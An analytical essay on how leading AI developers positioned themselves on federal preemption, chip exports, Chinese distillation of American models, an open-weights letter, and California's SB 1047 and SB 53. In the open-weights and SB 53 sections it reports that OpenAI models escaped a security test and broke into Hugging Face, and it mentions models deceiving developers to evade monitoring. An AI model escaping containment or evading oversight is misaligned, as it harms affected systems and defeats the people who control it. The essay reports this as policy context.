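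There is a reasonable case for giving this work to federal officials, who hold classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that a state regulator lacks. One set of expert tests would also be cheaper than fifty, and the promise of legal protection might bring in companies that would otherwise refuse. But Lehane's answer doesn't meet Ball's objection, because a company could take part in a voluntary review, receive its protection, and still release a model that the reviewers thought dangerous. State regulators could not stop the release, and injured people might not be able to sue. OpenAI named no federal duty on testing or release that it would accept in exchange for preemption, which suggests that removing the state duties mattered more to it than creating a national one.

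### China as the reason for relief

OpenAI connected the two sets of requests by arguing that burdens on American companies benefit China. Lehane argued that China gains from every burdensome state law because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. On copyright, he argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever data they liked, and that if American companies could not rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a protected work without the owner's consent, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fortune (2025) remarked on how often OpenAI invoked China in its proposals.

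The argument about state law is partly right. A developer in Hangzhou with no American staff or assets could ignore a Californian testing rule that OpenAI would have to obey. How much this helps China depends on how long the rule delays an American model, and Lehane gave no estimate. He cited 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year, but the exemption he described covered only rules about the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal noted that states were considering measures on everything from deepfakes to bias. The count is therefore a poor measure of the burden he wanted to lift.

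On copyright, he compared free access to data with no access. He left out the possibility that American companies would pay for licences, which would raise their costs and might slow them down but would not end the race. The same reasoning could also justify relief from almost any American law that Chinese companies don't have to obey, including laws on pollution or wages. To be persuasive, the argument needs some measure of how much a given law shortens the American lead, and a reason to think the lost time matters more than the law's protection.

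OpenAI would have wanted most of what it requested even if DeepSeek had never existed. It would still have preferred one regulator to many, and it would have wanted a broad reading of fair use because The New York Times had sued it over training data in 2023. Cheaper power and faster government contracts would also have helped it. The requests about Chinese access to chips and about Huawei didn't depend on DeepSeek either, since the chip controls were older than R1 and Huawei was already selling AI chips. Only the request to bar Chinese models depends on DeepSeek, or on some other Chinese developer whose models foreigners want to use.

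Google made similar requests on the same day without giving DeepSeek as a reason. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, copyright exceptions that allow training, and limits on developers' liability. It referred to global competition in general terms, but named China only in a passage about patents. So a large American developer could want the same relief for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI may still have believed its argument about China, since delay matters more when a competitor is closer. But DeepSeek was at most an additional reason for requests that OpenAI had other grounds to make.

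### What Anthropic and Google asked for

The three companies differed most on chip exports and their own obligations. Meyer (2025) compared the submissions for Fortune and noted that Meta had not publicised its proposals.

| Subject | OpenAI, 13 March | Anthropic, 6 March | Google, 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Keep controls on China, ease them for allies | Tighten controls, including on the H20 | "Balanced" controls; diffusion rule too hard on US cloud companies |
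| Testing of own models | Voluntary | Mandatory if evidence shows critical national security risks | Voluntary federal evaluations |
| State AI laws | Preempt rules on frontier model security for companies that take part in testing | No request | Preempt laws that affect frontier models |
| Liability | Protection for companies that take part in testing | No request | No developer liability for misuse by customers or users |
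| Copyright | Protect fair use | No request | Protect fair use and data-mining exceptions |
| Chinese models | Consider a ban in allied data centres | Test foreign and domestic models alike | No request |

Anthropic (2025) wanted to tighten chip limits on some of the countries for which OpenAI wanted to loosen them. The diffusion rule let buyers in second-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic asked the administration to consider lowering that number. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI proposed limiting the second tier to countries with a record of letting chips leak to China.

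Anthropic was also more willing to accept a duty of its own. It wrote that developers like itself "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It wanted the government to build up its testing capacity before deciding whether such evidence existed. But Anthropic could have asked for mandatory testing at once, since it reported in the same submission that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

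Anthropic's silence on state law and copyright is weak evidence of restraint, because it stood to gain from most of the relief OpenAI and Google sought. But its position changed little afterwards. When the administration published the Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed much of it but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development.

Google opposed limits on its own work more firmly than OpenAI did. It complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", although Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. It also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. But it asked for few new limits on Chinese companies beyond better enforcement of the export controls. Google's requests were therefore hard to reconcile with Hassabis's warning, but they were less asymmetric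 than OpenAI's because Google wanted light rules nearly everywhere.

### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI had taken a different position two years earlier. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of more powerful models. According to the official U.S. Senate record, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, he answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that he told another senator he would create an agency to grant and revoke such licences.

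On 8 May 2025, eight weeks after Lehane's letter, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. A senator asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to a machine transcript by Coconote. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this answer with his earlier support for licensing.

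The wording of the question somewhat exaggerates the change, since a supporter of light licensing could also object to a heavy-handed version. But a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, and in 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse to grant one. He also suggested in 2025 that the industry could be trusted to work out the right standards for itself, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

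OpenAI also changed its position on liability. In 2023 Graham asked whether people harmed by AI could sue the company that made it. Altman said there needed to be "clear responsibility by the companies" and did not claim the legal immunity that protects social media platforms from suits over their users' posts. In 2025 Lehane asked for liability protection.

The change was smaller on copyright. Altman told Senator Marsha Blackburn in 2023 that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used". But when she asked him to promise not to train on artists' copyrighted work without their consent, he did not. In his letter, Lehane treated the European Union's opt-outs, which let creators withhold their work from training, as an obstacle to innovation.

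Altman had already called American leadership "critical" to developing AI with democratic values in 2023. At that time, he suggested that the United States could use its power over the chip supply to bring other countries into common safety standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. In 2025 OpenAI instead wanted Washington to use chip exports to win markets and protect America's lead, and gave Chinese competition as a reason for fewer rules at home.

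*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". The mood in Washington had changed. Senators had spent the 2023 hearing discussing how to control AI, while the title of the 2025 hearing began "Winning the AI Race". Political feasibility could explain why OpenAI stopped asking for licences, and it fits the company's return to mandatory national rules in September 2026. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for preemption, which Lehane acknowledged in a footnote would also take an act of Congress. OpenAI was therefore willing to seek a new federal statute in 2025, at least one that would relieve it of duties.

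A narrower lead over China explains more of the change. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek had shown the American lead to be "not wide" and shrinking. For those who think the US must stay ahead of China, that is a reason to resist long delays, but they could still accept short mandatory tests, and Lehane did not offer any. Commercial interest more easily explains OpenAI's position in both years. In 2023 OpenAI was ahead of its competitors, and a licensing system could have made it harder for them to catch up. By 2025 it faced a cheap Chinese competitor that American regulators could not easily reach, so the same system would have burdened OpenAI more than that competitor.

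## Restricting Chinese models

In March 2025 Lehane asked the White House to consider barring Chinese models from allied data centres. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic complained publicly that Chinese companies were building their models by distilling American ones.

### How distillation saves chips

A developer that wants to distil a competitor's model writes many tasks, such as coding problems. It sends them to the stronger model through an ordinary account, saves the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Much of the cost this avoids is in the later stages of training. A model trained by reinforcement learning may have to attempt a hard problem many times, and its developer pays for the computing time of every failed attempt. A worked solution from a stronger model replaces many of those attempts. The developer also avoids some of the experiments that the other company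 ran to learn how to make a model reason well.

The stronger model can help in other ways too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek reasoning examples to train on. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. And it had Claude produce censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to avoid those subjects.

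Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate", but objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

A distilled model learns only from the tasks its developer thought to send to the original model, and a developer that relies on distillation has to wait for each new American model. Anthropic says, for example, that when it released a new version of Claude, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Amodei wrote in July that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. He thinks the main harm is that distillation partly makes up for the chips that export controls deny to China.

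### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek's employees had sent requests through third-party services to get around its access restrictions and had used unauthorised resellers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

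On 23 February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

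Sixteen million exchanges would be a lot for one customer, but they contain little text compared with what developers use to train a frontier model. Models read text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. If each exchange held 5,000 tokens, which is a generous guess, the three campaigns would have yielded 80 billion. Developers may use ten trillion or more in the first stage of training, so the distilled text would have been less than 1 per cent of the total. It could still have mattered a great deal in the later stages, where developers use far less data and good examples of reasoning are scarce. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions on the Chinese companies, but acknowledges that the public record in spring 2026 did not show how central distillation was to any one of them.

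The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them build defences, and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, but he imposed no penalties. Asia Times quotes him as conceding that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". On 22 April, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of the companies responsible and let the president freeze their American assets.

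The threats became specific on 22 July, six days after Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and putting the company on a trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot also denied the charge, according to Exame's *Para Zuckerberg, banir IA da China não é vantagem para os EUA* (2026).

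On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic had originally accused. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They repeated the charge about Fable and K3, and called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. They advised American developers to share intelligence and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

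The agencies gave more detail than the companies had, but some of it is careless. They said that DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of those models existed. It could have used some of them for later versions of V3 and R1, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5, one of the twelve, until August 2025. The agencies also said that Moonshot had distilled GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so Moonshot could run it on its own computers without a false account. These errors are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of the main accusation, though they don't refute it.

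China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the accusations as groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also called distillation "a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones, and accused the United States of "double standards". American developers do distil models, but this doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to distil other developers' models.

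### The accusers' own training data

The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns where American developers got their own data. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that commentators brought up the settlement within a day of Anthropic's accusation, along with a separate case over its scraping of Reddit. OpenAI and Anthropic had both defended their data collection as fair use. The comparison favours the Chinese companies in one respect, since they paid for at least some of what they took by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, according to the security agencies.

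Anthropic can reply that its complaint concerns broken agreements. A company that opens an account accepts the terms of service, and one that opens thousands under false identities is deceiving the seller. Authors had no such agreement with Anthropic and had to rely on copyright law. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls contract the strongest legal theory against distillers in most cases, although terms of service don't bind anyone who never agreed to them. But companies usually deal with a breach of contract by suing, so this reply does little to justify sanctions.

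Another reply is based on Anthropic's warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the warning is right, such a model is dangerous regardless of how the company whose model was copied treated authors. But any capable model without safeguards is dangerous, including one that an American company trained entirely on licensed data. The safety argument is therefore a stronger reason to test every capable model than to ban copying.

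Anthropic's remaining argument is that distillation helps China in the AI race by letting it get more from a limited supply of chips. Anyone who accepts the case for export controls therefore has a reason to stop it. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers point out that Anthropic sells models to American defence customers. They argue that its objection is to capability in the hands of the wrong state, which may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument". That objection is consistent with Anthropic's worry about Chinese military dominance, but it means that a crackdown on distillation shows little about how seriously the company takes the risk of losing control of its own models.

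### Kimi K3 and the reports of a ban

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it was the world's largest open-weight model. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and that its release made American technology shares fall. On 26 July Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download. Chinese models were already popular with American businesses. Exame's *O caminho que Trump pode seguir para tirar a IA chinesa* (2026) reported that month that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese and open-weight.

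Axios reported on 20 July that the Trump administration had considered several restrictions on Chinese models during the previous year. The trade news site PPC Land lists them. Commerce officials considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List and circulated draft rules to keep Chinese models out of domestic supply chains. Security officials considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had since left. One source said that leading AI developers or their allies approached the administration every three to five months to propose banning open-source models.

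Dean Ball, who had questioned OpenAI's preemption proposal in 2025, was by then a strategist at OpenAI. He predicted that the government could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He added that officials would not want to scare the big cloud companies away from serving these models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". His forecast reads partly as advice, and OpenAI stood to gain if officials followed it.

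The New York Times later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds. Its sources said senior officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on business between American cloud companies and the makers of Chinese open-weight models. The administration turned to making American models more competitive after other technology companies protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI told the Times that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness. Anthropic declined to comment. The Times report relies on unnamed officials, and "restrictions" could mean anything from an entry on the Entity List to a complete ban.

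### The open-weights letter and Amodei's answer

The protests included an open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which doesn't mention China. Its signatories argue that open-weight models spare start-ups and universities the cost of training their own, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their data. They ask for more compute for researchers and oppose "premature restrictions on open models". They acknowledge that developers can't recall released weights, but argue that closed models can also fail and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

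The signatories also defend distillation as a normal technique, which surprised Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they want to address with "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". OpenAI could therefore sign without withdrawing its accusation against DeepSeek.

About 25 organisations signed at first, and 235 had signed by 2 August. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Meta and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, also signed. Anthropic was then the only one of the five leading American developers that had not signed.

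David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House and until recently its AI czar, had already written on 19 July that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". After Anthropic refused to sign, he said the industry needed to watch the company "like a hawk", according to Mint. In a Financial Times interview, Zuckerberg said he doubted that frontier developers who helped to review other companies' models would want an open-source model to succeed. He warned of "regulatory capture", in which leading companies turn their industry's rules to their own advantage. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power* reported that, in another interview, he called rival developers' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

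Amodei replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, published by Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning their use by American businesses would not stop China from secretly training a model for its army, nor would it stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

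He asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, for the reasons he had given since 2025
- action against distillation on an industrial scale
- mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, American or foreign

The proposals he praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

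Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that open weights help defenders. An incident that month supported the signatories' view. OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The closed models available to Hugging Face's defenders restricted the cyber capabilities they needed, and Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports that the defenders used open models to repair the damage. Amodei's example came from biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence against it would take years. Both examples are plausible, because defenders can often patch software within days but can't vaccinate a population that fast. Amodei wanted each model tested to settle the question.

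### A ban, a rule against copying, and a test for everyone

The accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban conflates measures that restrict different people. A product ban would stop Americans from using a Chinese model, however its maker had built it. It would place no duty on American developers' own models and would remove some of their cheapest competition, which makes it the most asymmetric of the measures under discussion. In 2025, OpenAI suggested a version of it for data centres in allied countries.

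A rule against copying would punish a developer for how it built its model. It could also apply to American companies, but the House bill covers only entities from "countries of concern". An American start-up that secretly distilled Claude would risk a lawsuit, while a Chinese one could have its American assets frozen. The rule would mostly protect the companies with the best models, since those models are the ones worth copying.

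Mandatory testing would also bind Anthropic, but Mishcon de Reya's lawyers note that a rich frontier developer can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. They approve of exempting smaller developers, but don't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone. Even a neutral test might favour closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a tester would have to judge it without them, while a closed model might pass because of its safeguards. That result would be fair if the danger were real, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

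Sanctions and mandatory testing could both work much like a product ban. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets for distilling Fable, American cloud companies might have to stop hosting K3. Just Security warns that such sanctions would raise hard questions for businesses that had built products on Chinese models. If Moonshot refused to take a mandatory American test, officials' main remedy would be to keep its model off American servers. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open-weight models "as a category". This leaves room for sanctions against a particular company, so his denial and The New York Times' report could both be true.

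### How the positions fit the companies' interests

| Company | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Sells chips to people who run open models, and has committed $26 billion to building its own | Planned to invest in Anthropic, which competes with open models |
| Microsoft | Organised the letter | Rents computing power to customers who use many different models | Has invested in OpenAI and planned to invest in Anthropic |
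| Meta | Signed, and opposed a ban | Has built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models | Had just released a closed model, Muse Spark, citing safety |
| Google | Signed late | Has a cloud business and publishes some open models | Keeps its best models closed and has accused Chinese companies of distillation |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Publishes some open models and could avoid a public quarrel | Sells closed models, and reportedly sought limits on Chinese competitors |
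| Anthropic | Refused to sign | Sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones | Argued publicly against a ban that would have helped it |

Businesses that use open models had their own reasons to sign the letter. DoorDash and Siemens, which both signed, had adopted Chinese AI tools. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with chips and computing power, did not sign at first but did so later.

Zuckerberg's position is the easiest to explain by self-interest. It is also the least hypocritical, since he had not signed the extinction statement and was not asking for limits on Chinese models. But he warned against concentrating AI in a few hands while keeping Muse Spark closed for safety reasons. He evidently accepts that some models are too risky to give away, which is close to Amodei's view, though they disagree about whether the developer or a mandatory test should decide.

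Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter fits its business interests, but signing would have been easier. OpenAI signed the letter, which didn't mention China, and gave up very little by doing so. Anthropic could have done the same and avoided Sacks's attacks while it was already in a legal dispute with the government. Its refusal suggests that it objected to the letter's safety claims, or at least didn't want its signature used against its own case for testing. Amodei's statement against a ban is weaker evidence, because many of the largest AI companies had already opposed one. Two of his three measures fall mainly on China, and only the third, testing, would restrict Anthropic's own releases. A columnist in Mint complained that his emphasis on chips would make Nvidia bear the cost of containing China.

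OpenAI's conduct is harder to defend. If The New York Times' sources are right, the company was seeking restrictions on Chinese competitors in the weeks before it signed a letter in favour of open competition. The letter doesn't mention China, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But OpenAI signed only after Google, Microsoft and Meta had turned against restrictions, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would have accepted if they had stayed quiet.

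## State laws on the companies' own models

Congress passed no binding rules for frontier models in 2023 or 2024, but California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, at the end of August 2024. The bill needed only the governor's signature to impose a legal duty on how the companies trained and released their own models. Each company had to decide whether to support a rule that could become law, and most stated their positions in writing.

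### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether it could cause "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 would have had to hire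 an independent auditor every year.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety at imminent risk, would have faced a fine of up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). For a model with a compute cost of $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state's attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a company before any harm occurred. But the bill did not require state approval before a model's release, so it was milder in this respect than the licensing agency that Altman had recommended to the US Senate in May 2023.

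### Anthropic's amendments and OpenAI's opposition

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in its current form but would support it if legislators adopted all of its changes. It mainly asked them to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but the state would not prescribe its contents. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company shared liability.

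Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have issued safety guidance. It asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, and it wanted courts to order dangerous model weights locked away rather than deleted.

Anthropic argued that the science of AI safety was too young for prescriptive rules. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and its staff had found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. Regulators who had never built a frontier model might choose the wrong tests and lock the industry into them. This objection deserves weight because Anthropic had tried to write such rules for itself.

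But liability is a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes that Anthropic warns about. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Anthropic did propose to let the state act against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", but without an expert office, the state might not have recognised such a risk in time.

Legislators adopted many of the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but kept outside audits and the 72-hour deadline. In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Amodei placed the new bill halfway between Anthropic's version and the original (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its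 benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". Amodei thought companies like his could manage the burden. He preferred federal rules in principle but doubted that Congress would act in time, since he expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years.

He told a governor who was weighing a veto that a binding rule on Anthropic was probably worth having, though he did not quite endorse the bill. No other leading developer wrote anything similar.

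OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks because they have the expertise, and that state rules might drive companies and engineers out of California. Wiener recalled in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus, which never happened.

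Kwon's case for federal rules would have been stronger if he had named one that bound OpenAI. He cited three bills in Congress that the company supported. One would establish the US AI Safety Institute in law, another would share computing resources with researchers, and the third would fund AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model or hold one back. He also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which did require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but he praised it for its voluntary commitments. Republicans had already promised to repeal the order, as The Markup noted, and Trump did so in January 2025.

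Meta made a more specific complaint in June 2024, when Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill as passed partly supports his complaint. Meta would have had to judge before each release what other people might do with a modified version of the model. That rule would have burdened OpenAI less, because OpenAI could correct a closed model after release. Meta would not have had to recall copies of its Llama models that people had already downloaded, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Google also wrote to legislators opposing the bill.

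Musk, by contrast, supported SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that he posted on 26 August that it was "a tough call", but that California should "probably pass" the bill. It would have covered his own company, xAI, once xAI trained a large enough model. Musk was the only head of a leading developer to support the bill in public without asking for changes, though posting took little effort.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing (Newsom, 2024). He objected that a threshold based on cost and compute would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and would impose strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold but much lighter duties, so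 the weight of the duties had probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

### Competition with China as a reason for the veto

Kwon wrote that federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI companies, told Wiener that his bill would "weaken the United States’ position as the global leader in technology". Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

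Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but Chinese open models still pulled ahead of American ones. DeepSeek released R1 less than four months after the veto, and by July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. American open models might have done even worse if the bill had become law, so this doesn't show that the bill was harmless.

Kwon did not estimate how much time or money OpenAI would lose because of the bill. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had applied its own similar policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. OpenAI and Google had adopted comparable policies, and for them SB 1047 would mainly have added audits, legal work and the risk of a court order.

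If all this had cost $10 million a year, taken from the budget for training one model, a developer with $100 million to spend would have lost a tenth of its compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, that loss would have set the developer back by about four weeks. With a budget of $1 billion, the delay would have been less than three days. Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind American models, so on these assumptions even the smallest covered developer would have kept most of its lead.

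A court order or a failed safety test could have caused a much longer delay. But a company that believes its own warnings should accept a delay when its model poses an unreasonable risk. It can still reasonably fear a mistaken order, which is why Anthropic asked the state to use its powers sparingly.

### SB 53, a law about disclosure

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on those risks when they release a new model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.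 The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover.

SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its published framework, but the company writes that framework itself and can weaken it later, so long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no test that a model must pass and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous one.

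Legislators had already weakened the bill to meet objections. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also be reportable. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's models escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Developers might therefore not have to report such an escape, even though it is an early form of the danger the companies' leaders have warned about.

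Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, while repeating that it would prefer federal rules. The committee's summary lists no other frontier developer as a supporter. As in Anthropic's 2024 proposal, companies choose the contents of their safety plans, the state punishes false statements about those plans, and developers get 15 days to report an incident. But SB 53 leaves out the liability rule that Anthropic had called the proposal's core. In August 2024 Amodei had warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. He told KQED in 2025 that SB 53 could go further, and that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its tests might quickly become outdated.

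Endorsing SB 53 committed Anthropic to little that it had not already promised. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill put into law the voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Anthropic may therefore have supported the bill out of self-interest, but the other three had made similar promises and would have had the same reason to support it.

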